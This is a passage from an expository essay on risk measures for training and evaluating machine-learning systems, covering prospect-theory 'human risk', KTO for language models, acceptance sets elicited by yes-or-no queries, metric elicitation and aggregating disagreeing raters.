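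Together, the two functions make a 5% chance of losing 100 as bad as a certain loss of about 8, and a 95% chance as bad as a certain loss of about 83. Someone who follows the theory will therefore pay more than the average loss to avoid an unlikely large loss, but will gamble to avoid a nearly certain one.

### Human risk

Liu and colleagues kept the weighting of probabilities and left out the reference point and the value function. If $F(L)$ is the share of cases with a loss of at most $L$, their human risk is

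$$R_H(L) = \mathbb{E}\big[L\,w'(F(L))\big] = \int_0^1 \mathrm{VaR}_u(L)\,w'(u)\,du,$$

where $w'$ is the slope of a weighting curve. This has the form of a spectral risk measure, except that the weights fall before they rise. The first expression assumes that no two cases have the same loss. If we apply it to model B, which always loses 5.01, every case has the top rank and the risk comes out as 12.02 instead of 5.01. The integral gives the right answer with or without ties.

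The slope of the 1992 curve is infinite at both ends, so Liu and colleagues used a polynomial with finite slopes:

$$w(u) = \frac{3-3b}{a^2-a+1}\big(u^3-(a+1)u^2+au\big)+u.$$

The curve crosses the diagonal at $a$, and $b$ controls how far it departs from a straight line. At $b = 1$, human risk is the expected loss. In their experiments with real data, they set $a = 0.5$ to make the curve symmetric and $b = 0.3$ to bring it close to the 1992 estimate for large losses. The weight at rank $u$ is then

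$$w'(u) = 8.4\,(u-0.5)^2+0.3.$$

The weight is 2.4 for the smallest and largest losses and 0.3 for the median loss. The worst and best tenths of cases each carry 20% of the total weight. This weighting is mild compared with CVaR at 0.9, which puts all the weight on the worst tenth.

Liu and colleagues also derive a similar curve from information theory, where the surprisal of an event is minus the logarithm of its probability. They weight each loss by the average surprisal of two events, a loss at least that large and a loss at most that large. The polynomial approximates the resulting curve at $b \approx 0.69$. But the surprisal weights have no upper limit, which can make the risk hard to estimate when large losses are common.

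Training repeats three steps:

1. Compute the loss of every example and rank the losses.
2. Give the example at rank $u$ the weight $w'(u)$.
3. Take an ordinary gradient step with these weights, treating them as fixed.

The third step is a shortcut, because changing the parameters also changes the ranks. Liu and colleagues found that it worked in their experiments and left finding a provably good algorithm as an open problem. The ranks also complicate the statistical theory. Holland and Tanabe point out that each example's weight depends on the whole sample, so the weighted losses are no longer independent. *Supervised Learning with General Risk Functionals* (2022) handles this by bounding the error in the estimated loss distribution for every model in a class at once. The same bound covers many risk measures.

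### Three experiments

Liu and colleagues first tried human risk on simulated data in which one rule generated 95% of the cases and a slightly different rule generated the rest. They fitted a linear model to 2,000 points and tested it on 20,000. For every $b$ below 1 that they tried, training on human risk gave a lower loss on the minority than ordinary least squares did, but a higher average loss. CVaR at high levels lowered the minority's loss further, but raised the majority's.

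The second experiment used logistic regression, trained on 90% of the records in the COMPAS data on reoffending. The test records were split into two groups by each of seven attributes in turn, and the error rate of the worse-served group was recorded. Training with human risk gave more errors than ordinary training, but its worst-group error varied less from one attribute to the next. That does not imply smaller gaps between groups, because two attributes can have the same worst-group error while one has a large gap between its groups and the other has none.

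The third experiment trained a neural network to predict gender from photographs of faces, with ten random seeds. The groups were white people and people of other races.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Human risk | Standard deviation between runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 0.8767 | 0.8751 | about 0.006 |
| Gap in share of positive predictions | −0.0881 | −0.0825 | about 0.021 |
| Gap in true positive rates | −0.0502 | −0.0440 | about 0.026 |
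| Average gap in true and false positive rates | −0.0173 | −0.0116 | about 0.020 |
| Theil index of inequality (lower is better) | 0.0855 | 0.0859 | about 0.006 |

All three gaps shrank, but by less than a third of a standard deviation. With ten runs, these changes are smaller than the standard error of each average, so the table does not show that human risk made the network fairer. The Theil index was very slightly worse.

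### Which groups gain weight

The conference's reviewers saw the same weakness. One called the effects small and noisy, and asked Liu and colleagues why avoiding drastic losses should help minority groups in particular. The summary of the reviews described the submission as "a borderline paper" and included a request to justify the link to fairness.

Under these weights, a group gains influence if its losses are at either end of the ranking, as the simulated minority's were. But a group that makes up a tenth of the cases, with all its losses between the 45th and 55th percentiles, would get a share of the weight equal to $w(0.55)-w(0.45)$, or about 3%. Training on human risk would therefore give this group less than a third of the influence it has in the ordinary average.

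Another reviewer asked whether the extra weight on the smallest losses was necessary, and suspected that it could cause unfairness. In principle it can, because the easiest case has eight times the weight of the median case. Lowering the easiest case's loss by 1 therefore offsets raising the median case's loss by almost 8. In practice, the harm may be limited. With the logistic loss, examples that the model already handles well have tiny gradients, which remain tiny when multiplied by 2.4. If so, the useful part of human risk is its emphasis on large losses, which CVaR and other spectral measures provide without the risk of favouring easy cases.

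If low human risk did cause fairness, then minimising it more thoroughly should produce fairer models. Xiao, Ge and colleagues (2023) provide a rough test in *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Loss Minimization*. Their algorithm treats a linear classifier's scores on the training examples as variables separate from its parameters. It updates the scores and the parameters in turn, with a penalty for disagreement between them. Under some conditions, it provably approaches a point that small changes cannot improve, though not necessarily the global minimum. They compared the algorithm with two gradient methods on the same task.

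| Algorithm | Training objective | Accuracy | Gap in positive predictions | Gap in true positive rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stochastic subgradient | 0.609 | 63.3% | 0.046 | 0.016 |
| LSVRG, uniform version | 0.538 | 74.5% | 0.059 | 0.023 |
| New algorithm | 0.496 | 77.6% | 0.030 | 0.052 |

The best optimiser had the highest accuracy and the smallest gap in positive predictions, but its gap in true positive rates was more than three times that of the worst optimiser. Xiao and colleagues emphasise that most of their fairness scores improved. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of human risk, because a very inaccurate classifier can also have small gaps. Still, the results show no sign of a general link between human risk and fairness.

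### Likely losses count for too little

For the 5% chance of losing 100, human risk with the settings above is

$$100\,w(0.05) = 11.0,$$

which exceeds the mean of 5, as a cautious developer would want. For a 95% chance of losing 100, it is $100\,w(0.95) = 89.0$, although the mean is 95. A certain loss of 92 therefore has a higher human risk than a gamble that loses more on average and can also lose more in a single case.

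This violates aversity, which requires the risk to exceed the expected loss whenever the loss varies. For a loss of 100 with probability $p$, human risk is above the mean when $p$ is below one half and below the mean when $p$ is above one half. If the losses are spread symmetrically around their average, human risk equals the average, however wide the spread. A coin toss between 0 and 100 scores 50, the same as a certain loss of 50. On the 1992 curve for losses, it would score 45.

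Human risk depends on how lopsided the distribution of losses is. Liu and colleagues show this with a family of models whose losses all have a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. One model loses 4 with probability 0.1 and 2/3 otherwise, and its human risk is 1.34. Its mirror image gains 2 with probability 0.1 and loses 4/3 otherwise, and its human risk is 0.66. The mean plus any multiple of the variance would be the same for both. Someone who fears rare disasters would want the first model to be rated as riskier, but human risk also assigns lower risk to models that usually do badly and occasionally do very well.

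Human risk is not coherent either, because its weights sometimes fall as the rank of the loss rises, and a coherent spectral measure's weights never do. It satisfies monotonicity, translation invariance and positive homogeneity, but not subadditivity. Suppose two models each lose 100 on 95% of cases and nothing on the other 5%, and they never both have zero loss on the same case. Each has a human risk of 89.0, for a total of 178.0. Their combined loss is 200 on 90% of cases and 100 on the rest, and its human risk is higher, at 179.9. Human risk is therefore not convex, so training can get stuck at a suboptimal solution even with a linear classifier.

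Liu and colleagues ended by asking whether human risk has a dual form, as CVaR does. It has none of the worst-case kind, because a worst case over any set of distributions is subadditive. But their weight function does allow a mixed form. We can split $8.4(u-0.5)^2$ into the part above the median and the part below it, each of which integrates to 0.35. The upper part is a multiple of a coherent spectral weight and gives a worst case. The lower part is its mirror image and gives a best case over the same set $\mathcal{Q}$:

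$$R_H(L) = 0.3\,\mathbb{E}[L] + 0.35\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\mathbb{E}_Q[L] + 0.35\inf_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\mathbb{E}_Q[L].$$

A developer who minimises human risk thus prepares for bad changes in the data and relies equally on good ones. Unlike CVaR, human risk can be lower than the average loss even if the data stay the same, as in the gamble with a mean of 95 and a human risk of 89.

### Do people weigh risk this way?

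One could accept these flaws if human risk described people accurately and the aim was to match their judgement. But little evidence supports the settings $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.3$. Harrison and Swarthout (2016), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, point out that Tversky and Kahneman had only 25 subjects, whose choices had no monetary consequences. Tversky and Kahneman also reported the median of each parameter separately, without standard errors, so their constants may not describe any one person. The symmetric curve simplifies further, since Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, reports that measured curves cross the diagonal at about 1/3.

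In larger experiments with real money, Harrison and Swarthout gave 177 undergraduates and 94 MBA students 100 choices each between pairs of lotteries, then tested which theory best described each person. Just over a quarter fitted expected utility theory, in which people weight the value of each outcome by its actual probability. About 60% fitted rank-dependent utility, which adds weights that depend on an outcome's rank but has no reference point. Prospect theory rarely fitted an individual's choices better than these models by a statistically significant margin. Most subjects who received money and then faced possible losses seemed to consider only the total they would take home.

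The results were less clear when the choices were pooled. Among the undergraduates, prospect theory predicted 76% of choices and rank-dependent utility 73%. Two statistical tests favoured prospect theory, but rank-dependent utility had the higher overall likelihood.

Human risk keeps rank weights and drops the reference point, which these results seem to support, but it also assumes that twice the loss is twice as bad. In *Varieties of Paternalism and the Heterogeneity of Utility Structures*, Harrison and Ross describe this combination of rank weights and linear utility as a separate theory, called Dual Theory. Harrison and Swarthout found "virtually no support" for it.

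A loss function need not be in dollars. If it measured how much each error matters to the person affected, human risk would amount to rank-dependent utility, the theory that fitted most subjects. But the losses used in training rarely measure this. The logarithmic loss measures how little probability a classifier gave to the right label, and nobody has shown that a patient minds a loss of 4 twice as much as a loss of 2. One of the 2019 reviewers similarly complained that human risk minimisation was missing "the 'human'". To test human risk, researchers would have to ask people to choose between models with different patterns of error, then check whether it predicts their choices better than expected loss or CVaR.

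### When a choice is a mistake

Even a perfect description of people's choices would not show that a model should copy them. Harrison and Ross give the example of someone who buys insurance at a price that leaves them worse off. If every purchase proved that the buyer was better off, nobody could buy bad insurance, so Harrison and Ross estimate a person's attitude to risk from many other choices and count the purchase as a mistake if it conflicts with that attitude.

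The weighting of probabilities may itself be a kind of mistake. In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) asked people to value lotteries and also guaranteed payments split into parts to look like lotteries, such as a sure payment of 10% of \$25. They showed the same patterns when valuing the guaranteed payments, often just as strongly, although these involved no probabilities. This suggests that they found the calculation hard, and that their valuations of lotteries may reflect the same difficulty rather than a considered dislike of rare disasters.

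*Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment*, by Banki and colleagues (2025), traces the similarity to the 75% of subjects who got comprehension questions wrong. Oprea replied that some of the criticisms were of claims he had not made.

*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) used three diagnostic methods, with more than 4,000 subjects, to study when risky choices can be improved. It focused on caution over small sums and the common ratio effect, in which people change their preference between two prizes when the chances of both shrink in proportion. Comparing risky tasks with similar riskless ones suggested that these patterns were errors, whereas subjects' reported confidence suggested that the absence of the patterns was the error. Tests of whether subjects understood the task did not identify the patterns as errors, but they also missed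 many plainly wrong choices in riskless tasks. The patterns mostly faded when subjects recognised that a task involved no risk, but remained strong in risky tasks. This is evidence that the patterns are not just confusion, but it does not establish that people would endorse them on reflection.

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, use prospect theory to correct distortions in people's stated values, then recommend decisions by expected utility. Suppose a patient says that a sure loss of 11 is as bad as a 5% chance of a complication. Taken at face value, this implies that the complication has a loss of $11/0.05 = 220$. But if the patient gives a 5% chance a weight of 0.11, the loss is only $11/0.11 = 100$. A developer who follows this method would set the loss at 100 and train on the ordinary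 average. Training on human risk with a loss of 220 would count the patient's overweighting of rare events twice.

The number of cases also matters. A person might reasonably gamble once to escape a certain loss of 92. But if a hospital used a model on 1,000 patients, the expected total loss would be about 95,000 with the gamble and 92,000 with the certain loss. The gamble would spare some patients, but human risk favours it even if nobody has judged whether sparing them justifies the extra harm to the others.

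Fear of rare disasters can still be reasonable, for instance if one bad error could ruin someone. It justifies giving extra weight to the largest losses, which a coherent spectral measure can do, but not to the smallest ones.

### Language models and the value function

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), the best-known use of prospect theory in machine learning, applies the half of the theory that Liu and colleagues left out. Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced KTO in 2024 to train language models on responses that people have marked as desirable or undesirable. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the usual alternative at the time, needs pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one marked as preferred.

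KTO compares the model being trained, $\pi_\theta$, with a fixed reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, the "outcome" is the change in the response's log-probability,

$$r = \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

The reference point $z_0$ is an estimate of how far the model has drifted from the reference model overall. The training loss for a response is $\lambda - v$, where

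$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma(\beta(r-z_0)) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable}, \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(z_0-r)) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable}. \end{cases}$$

Here $\lambda$ is $\lambda_D$ or $\lambda_U$, depending on the label, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The logistic function replaces the 1992 power function, which made training unstable. Ethayarajh and colleagues left out probability weighting because people do not see the full distribution of a model's responses.

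KTO and human risk treat extreme examples in opposite ways. Human risk gives them the most weight. In KTO, $\sigma$ is steepest at the reference point and flattens on both sides, so at $\beta = 0.1$, a response 50 units from the reference point has less than a thirtieth of the effect of one at the reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this helps KTO ignore wrong labels, but they acknowledge that it may also ignore examples that are correct but hard to learn. Guarding against large losses therefore conflicts with resisting bad data even when the two methods draw on different halves of the same psychological theory.

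KTO matched or outperformed DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. To see which parts of the value function mattered, Ethayarajh and colleagues changed them one at a time while training a model on equal numbers of desirable and undesirable responses.

| Training | Arithmetic problems (GSM8K) | Mixed reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 40.0% | 44.1% |
| KTO, $\lambda_D = \lambda_U = 1$ | 53.5% | 52.6% |
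| KTO without a reference point | 49.5% | 49.0% |
| KTO with a straight-line value function | 42.0% | 6.1% |
| KTO, undesirable responses count double | 47.0% | 30.5% |
| KTO, desirable responses count double | 43.0% | 45.3% |

The reference point and the S-shape helped, but loss aversion did not. The version closest to the human ratio of 2.25 counted undesirable responses double, and it did much worse than the balanced version on both tests. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving desirable responses between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of undesirable ones, though they suggest the opposite for tasks such as preventing toxic text. So resemblance to people in general can't be what made KTO work. The benchmarks score correct answers, so they don't show whether users found the model's mistakes more acceptable.

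*Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) trains image generators with an objective similar to KTO's, and *MR-Align* (2025) builds on KTO's loss to make reasoning models more factual.

Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) restore the probability weighting in *Humanline*. Many training methods "clip" updates, ignoring a token (a word or part of a word) once its probability has moved too far from its value under the reference model. They prove that this clipping is a special case of sampling tokens with the distorted probabilities of prospect theory. Their method uses different clipping limits for increases and decreases, and regularly replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training.

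On instruction-following, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's win rate was 1.3 to 1.6 times as high when it was trained on fresh responses of its own as when it was trained on a fixed set. The new method closed this gap using only the fixed set, provided that the starting model already gave those responses fairly high probability. On mathematics, the new method performed no worse when it drew new training responses up to 64 times less often.

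The result on math problems makes the psychological explanation less convincing, because the method still helps when a program checks the answers and nobody's perception of probability affects the score. Clipping was originally designed to keep each update small, and that effect may be enough to explain the benefit. Measuring how people distort probabilities over a whole vocabulary is impractical, so *Humanline* assumes that they distort the probabilities of a model's outputs in the same way as the probabilities of winning money.

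### Learning what people want from risky choices

Prospect theory is a more natural fit when a system has to infer people's values from choices that involve risk. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, study this for a robot moving among pedestrians. Such a robot usually learns from a person's judgments about which of two actions is better. If the person overweights rare collisions and the robot's model assumes they don't, the robot may overestimate how bad the person considers collisions.

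Tung and colleagues simulated corridors, doorways and other scenes, with seven possible actions for the robot. They ran each action 50 times in each scene to estimate its outcomes, recording progress towards the goal, distance from pedestrians, collisions and two other features. Simulated users then compared actions using either expected utility or prospect theory. One learning system assumed expected utility, while the other estimated the user's distortions along with the importance of each feature.

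The second system chose actions much closer in value to those the users would have chosen when the users followed prospect theory. When they followed expected utility, the first system did better, because the second had extra parameters and so needed more data. Tung and colleagues have not yet tested the method on people. If real users are as varied as Harrison and Swarthout's subjects, a robot that assumes either theory for everybody will be wrong about many of them.

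The robot also scores higher when it reproduces the user's choice, including any distortions. With the same learned model, it could instead combine the estimated values with the true probabilities, in line with the correction that Bleichrodt and colleagues propose. With the weighting curve in this study and the 1992 exponent for losses, a user gives a 1% chance of collision a weight of almost 6%. A robot that copies the user would make a long detour to avoid that chance, while one that corrects for the distortion might go straight on. The detour wastes time if the user has only misjudged the odds, but if the user is frightened of being near a robot that might hit them, that fear is a harm and should be included in the loss.

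## How can people be asked directly what they accept?

The weights in human risk come from people's choices between sums of money. A developer could instead show people a model's errors and ask whether they would accept them. In the theory of risk measures, their answers would describe an acceptance set, which is the set of losses that a person or an authority is willing to accept. Every reasonable acceptance set defines a risk measure.

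### From acceptable losses to a risk measure

Let $\mathcal{A}$ be an acceptance set. The risk of a loss $L$ is the smallest amount that we would have to subtract from it in every case to make it acceptable:

$$\rho_{\mathcal{A}}(L) = \inf\{\,c : L - c \in \mathcal{A}\,\}.$$

A negative value means that the loss could rise by nearly that much in every case and still be acceptable. *Set-valued intrinsic measures of systemic risk* (2023) describes such a measure as a distance to the boundary of the acceptance set. In finance, this distance is the capital that a bank must add. We can also start with a risk measure and get an acceptance set by collecting every loss whose risk is at most 0. According to *Monetary Measures of Risk* (2018), risk measures and acceptance sets correspond basically one to one.

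Suppose a regulator imposes the chance constraint that the loss may exceed 10 in at most a tenth of cases. The smallest $c$ that makes $L$ acceptable is then $\mathrm{VaR}_{0.9}(L) - 10$. Model A has a risk of −10 and passes, because it loses 100 in only 5% of cases and nothing otherwise. Another regulator might accept a model if its worst tenth of cases lose at most 10 on average. The risk measure is then CVaR minus 10, and model A fails with a risk of 40.

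An acceptance set only has to contain some losses, exclude others, and include any loss that never exceeds an acceptable one. *Intrinsic risk measures* (2016) describes this as the "'minimal' human rationale". Translation invariance then follows from the formula. Convexity is an extra requirement, and the measure is convex exactly when every blend of two acceptable losses is also acceptable (*Monetary Risk Measures*, 2020).

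People can therefore test an axiom against their own judgement of particular cases. In the earlier hospital example, two models each harm a different 4% of patients. A rule that allows harm to at most 5% of patients allows either model, but not a blend that harms all 8% half as severely. If the hospital's staff think the blend is no worse than the two original models, they have a reason to change the rule.

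### Learning the set from yes-or-no answers

Most people can say yes or no to a single proposal, even though nobody can write out a whole acceptance set. *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Teh and Goldberg, 2026) studies how much a developer can learn from such answers. The developer has several versions of a system and sends each request to one of them at random, as companies do in A/B tests. The shares of traffic form a "lottery" over the versions. The only question the developer may ask a stakeholder, such as a customer or a regulator, is whether a particular lottery is acceptable.

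In their example, a cautious chatbot gives a harmful reply to 0.1% of risky prompts but refuses 15% of harmless requests. A permissive version has rates of 0.9% and 3%. If a share $q$ of conversations goes to the cautious version, the rates in per cent are

$$\text{harm} = 0.9 - 0.8q, \qquad \text{refusals} = 3 + 12q.$$

A safety team wants at most 0.5% harm, so the share $q$ of conversations sent to the cautious version must be at least 1/2. A customer wants at most 10% refusals, so $q$ can be at most 7/12. Neither version alone satisfies both, but a mixture with $q = 0.55$ does, with 0.46% harm and 9.6% refusals. If a regulator also caps harm at 0.3%, $q$ must be at least 3/4, which is above the customer's limit of 7/12, so no mixture satisfies everyone.

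The developer doesn't know these limits in advance but can find them by repeated halving. The customer rejects the cautious version alone and accepts the permissive one. The customer then accepts $q = 0.5$, because refusals would be 9%, rejects 0.75 and 0.625, and accepts 0.5625. Each answer halves the range that contains 7/12.

With $m$ versions, the developer repeats this search between pairs of versions, one acceptable and one not. In general, $m-1$ tipping points determine the whole boundary between the lotteries a stakeholder accepts and those they reject. If every score and threshold is a multiple of $\varepsilon$, learning the boundaries of $n$ stakeholders takes on the order of

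$$n\,m\,\log(1/\varepsilon)$$

questions. Teh and Goldberg prove that, with three or more versions, no deterministic method can reduce this by more than a constant factor. In their simulations with ten versions and $\varepsilon = 1/32$, the search takes 109 questions per stakeholder. That is practical if each stakeholder has an automated test with a fixed pass mark, but few people would answer 109 questions about traffic shares.

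### Choosing when nobody can satisfy everyone

The method in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) finds a mixture that satisfies everyone if one exists. Otherwise it reports that there is none, and the developer needs either a new version or a way to compare mixtures that don't satisfy everyone.

For the comparison, Teh and Goldberg measure how far a mixture is from each stakeholder's boundary. Let $x_j$ be the share of traffic for version $j$, $u_{ij}$ the score that stakeholder $i$ gives that version, and $\tau_i$ the lowest average score that $i$ accepts. The violation is

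$$v_i(x) = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \tau_i - \sum_j x_j u_{ij}\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_j (u_{ij} - \bar u_i)^2}},$$

where $\bar u_i$ is the mean of $i$'s scores over the versions. With two versions, this is $\sqrt 2$ times the share of traffic that the developer would have to move to satisfy the stakeholder. At $q = 0.75$, for example, the customer's refusal rate is 12%, two points too high. Moving a sixth of the traffic would correct it, so the violation is $\sqrt2/6 \approx 0.24$.

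The developer then minimises a power mean of the violations,

$$V_p(x) = \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} v_i(x)^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

At $p = 1$ this is the average violation, and larger values of $p$ give more weight to the largest violations.

| Cautious share | Harm | Refusals | Who rejects it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7/12 | 0.43% | 10% | regulator |
| 2/3 | 0.37% | 11% | regulator and customer |
| 3/4 | 0.30% | 12% | customer |
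| 1 | 0.10% | 15% | customer |

At $p = 1$, every share from 7/12 to 3/4 is equally good. For any larger $p$, the best share is 2/3, halfway between the two limits, but both the regulator and the customer reject that mixture. In a companion paper, *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries*, Teh and Goldberg (2026) minimise the number of rejections instead, which rules out the compromise. They point out that a small total violation can include many stakeholders whose requirements are each narrowly missed. But a count treats 12% refusals and 15% refusals as equally bad for the customer. The count is also harder to minimise when there are many versions. Even if the developer knows every boundary, no efficient algorithm can always get arbitrarily close to the minimum, unless P = NP.

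A developer with thousands of stakeholders can question only some of them, and both papers find that the way they are chosen matters. If the developer uses a fixed rule, everyone else could in the worst case reject the resulting mixture, even though another mixture would have suited everybody. A random sample avoids this, and the sample size needed for a given accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the population. In the companion paper's simulations with 500 stakeholders, optimising for a random 100 led to about 8 more rejections than the minimum, against a theoretical worst case of 400. The worst case appeared only in a population built to produce it, but a company that always consults its own teams and its largest customers still has no guarantee that anyone else will accept the mixture.

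### What yes and no leave out

The answers do not show how much a violation matters. Suppose a refusal delays one customer by a few seconds and denies another an urgent medical answer. If both set their limit at 10%, they give identical answers to every question. The violation formula also gives them the same value, because it measures how much traffic must be moved rather than harm. Teh and Goldberg use traffic as the unit because multiplying all of a stakeholder's scores and the threshold by the same number does not change any answer.

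For some stakeholders, even the distance can't be determined from their answers. A safety team might accept only version 1 and reject any mixture that sends a single request to version 2 or 3. Its answers don't show which of the two it considers worse. Teh and Goldberg plan for the largest violation that fits the answers. They prove that if a share $b$ of stakeholders is like this, the result is within $\sqrt2\,b^{1/p}$ of the optimum, and that no method based on such questions can avoid a loss proportional to $b^{1/p}$.

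A more basic limit is that the method relies on the assumption that each stakeholder judges an average, such as a rate of harmful replies. A cap on VaR fits this assumption, because the probability of exceeding a fixed loss is an average over versions, but a cap on CVaR does not. Suppose one version always loses 10, while another loses 100 in 1% of cases and nothing otherwise. Both have a CVaR of 10 at level 0.9, so a stakeholder with a limit of 10 accepts both. In an even mixture, the worst tenth of cases consists of the rare losses of 100 and many losses of 10, so the CVaR is 14.5 and the stakeholder rejects it. The search would wrongly count this mixture as acceptable, because it treats every mixture of two acceptable versions as acceptable. One remedy is to ask the stakeholder for a limit on the average excess over a fixed loss, which protects against large losses and is still an average.

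Stakeholders might also exaggerate. If the customer claims a limit of 8% refusals, the largest acceptable $q$ appears to be 5/12. The compromise for $p > 1$ then moves from 2/3 to 7/12, where refusals are exactly the 10% the customer really wanted. Teh and Goldberg handle random mistakes by repeating each question and taking the majority answer, but they leave strategic answers to future work. They tested the method only on simulated stakeholders.

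### Asking which errors are worse

Metric elicitation asks an easier question: which of two classifiers would you prefer? Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2018), in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*, introduced it to find out how much each kind of error matters to a person. Suppose a doctor values a classifier by

$$a\cdot TN + (1-a)\cdot TP,$$

where $TN$ is the share of patients whom it correctly clears and $TP$ the share whom it correctly diagnoses with cancer. A missed cancer then costs $1-a$ and a false alarm costs $a$. If a patient has cancer with probability $\eta$, raising the alarm is better when $(1-a)\,\eta \ge a\,(1-\eta)$, which simplifies to $\eta \ge a$. Finding the doctor's $a$ is therefore the same as finding the doctor's favourite alarm threshold. The procedure compares classifiers with different thresholds and halves the range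 after every four comparisons.

Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, tried metric elicitation with ten people, using a breast cancer dataset and diagrams of each classifier's results per 100 patients. For six people, a missed cancer was six to seven times as bad as a false alarm. For two it was about twice as bad, and for two about 31 times. These differences would affect treatment. A patient with a 20% estimated probability of cancer would be flagged under eight of the ten people's weightings, but not under the other two.

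Each person then compared 15 more random pairs of classifiers. The fitted weights predicted between 73% and 100% of each person's choices, and 91% on average. This figure is hard to judge without a baseline, because many random pairs may be so unequal that almost any weights would predict the choice. The interviews are more informative. All ten people knew which error was worse, but none could say with full confidence how much worse, and they found comparing two classifiers easier than naming a number. The ten were aged 25 to 28, and half reported no knowledge of healthcare, so their weights are not those of cancer patients or oncologists.

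Pairwise choices also can't replace questions about acceptance, because someone may prefer one of two classifiers and still consider both too dangerous to use. Metric elicitation supplies the loss function, which every risk measure takes as given. It doesn't determine how to weigh rare large losses, because the comparisons show only average rates.

### When raters disagree

A developer who has collected many people's judgements must then combine them. Training on human feedback usually averages the ratings, so a response that delights most people and appals a few can score higher than one that everybody finds good. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, instead apply entropic risk across raters. They define the value of a response as minus the entropic risk of the loss $-R$, where $R$ is the satisfaction of a randomly chosen rater and $\beta$ replaces $\gamma$.

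Suppose all raters give one response 7, while half of them give a second response 10 and the other half give it 5. The second response has the higher average, 7.5, but at $\beta = 1$ its value is 5.7, so the developer would choose the first. At $\beta = 0.1$ its value is 7.2, so the developer would choose the second.

DARC generates several responses to a prompt and picks the one with the highest value, without retraining the model. One variant takes all responses with close to the highest value and picks the one on which raters differ least. Zou and colleagues chose responses using some raters' scores and used other raters to judge the result. The "disputed" prompts below are the 20% of prompts with the most disagreement.

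| Choice of response | Average rating | Spread between raters | Average over worst tenth of prompts | Average rating, disputed prompts | Spread, disputed prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest average score | 7.56 | 0.67 | 6.73 | 7.62 | 1.00 |
| DARC | 7.84 | 0.60 | 7.36 | 8.18 | 0.74 |
| DARC, least disputed | 8.08 | 0.55 | 7.62 | 8.34 | 0.65 |

The gains were largest where people disagreed. On the disputed prompts, the last method won 51 comparisons against the first, tied 45 and lost 4. On the fifth of prompts with the least disagreement, it won 11, tied 80 and lost 9.

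At least part of the gain in average rating must come from noise in the scores, because no method could beat one that knew each response's true average rating and picked the highest. A response with a high but uneven score is more likely to rank highly by luck, and DARC avoids such responses. This is useful, but it is a different benefit from protecting people with minority views.

The tail in the table is also taken over prompts rather than raters. If nine raters give a response 9 and the tenth gives it 0, its average is 8.1, so its prompt would not be among the worst tenth. A CVaR over raters at level 0.9 would expose the tenth rater's dissatisfaction, because the least satisfied tenth of raters has an average of 0. Zou and colleagues do not report this figure, so the evidence for their method covers typical disagreement but not the people it serves worst.

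Most developers don't have several ratings for every response. As a substitute, Zou and colleagues reword a response in several ways and measure how much a reward model's score varies. This variation had a correlation of 0.65 with human disagreement, or 0.41 after allowing for the average score and the length of the response. The method identified 64 of the 100 prompts on which people disagreed most. It is good enough for deciding which responses people should check, but a reward model's sensitivity to wording is a poor substitute for people's objections.

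### Dread, choice and control

All these methods assume that people judge a system by its errors. Research on other technologies suggests that people also care how they come to be exposed to a risk. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), Chauncey Starr compared accident statistics with economic data and concluded that the public accepts about a thousand times as much risk from activities people choose, such as skiing, as from those imposed on them. This inference is debatable because people may put up with a risk only because they don't know about it or can't avoid it.

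In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The participants also rated each risk on nine features, including how voluntary, controllable and dreaded it was. These ratings largely reduced to two dimensions, which helped to predict how much risk the participants would accept for a given benefit. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic called one of these dimensions "dread". It combines a lack of control with catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the more strictly people wanted the government to regulate it.

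The 1978 sample was small and unrepresentative, and these studies predate modern AI, so their numbers do not apply to it. Their qualitative result is still a problem for any measure based only on losses. Suppose two clinics use the same diagnostic model, which makes the same errors on the same patients, but only one clinic lets patients ask for a doctor instead. As in the earlier explainability example, the losses are equal in every case, so every risk measure gives the two clinics the same value. Patients may reasonably accept the arrangement that gives them this choice and reject the one that doesn't.

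A developer could add a penalty for lack of choice to the loss, but would then have to determine its size. Setting a stricter limit for systems that people cannot avoid may be simpler. With yes-or-no questions, the developer can include "with a right to opt out" as a separate version on the menu, so that stakeholders' answers can reflect choice and control without anyone having to quantify them. Lack of choice is also an issue with random routing, because users do not choose which version answers them.

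### Who sets the limit?

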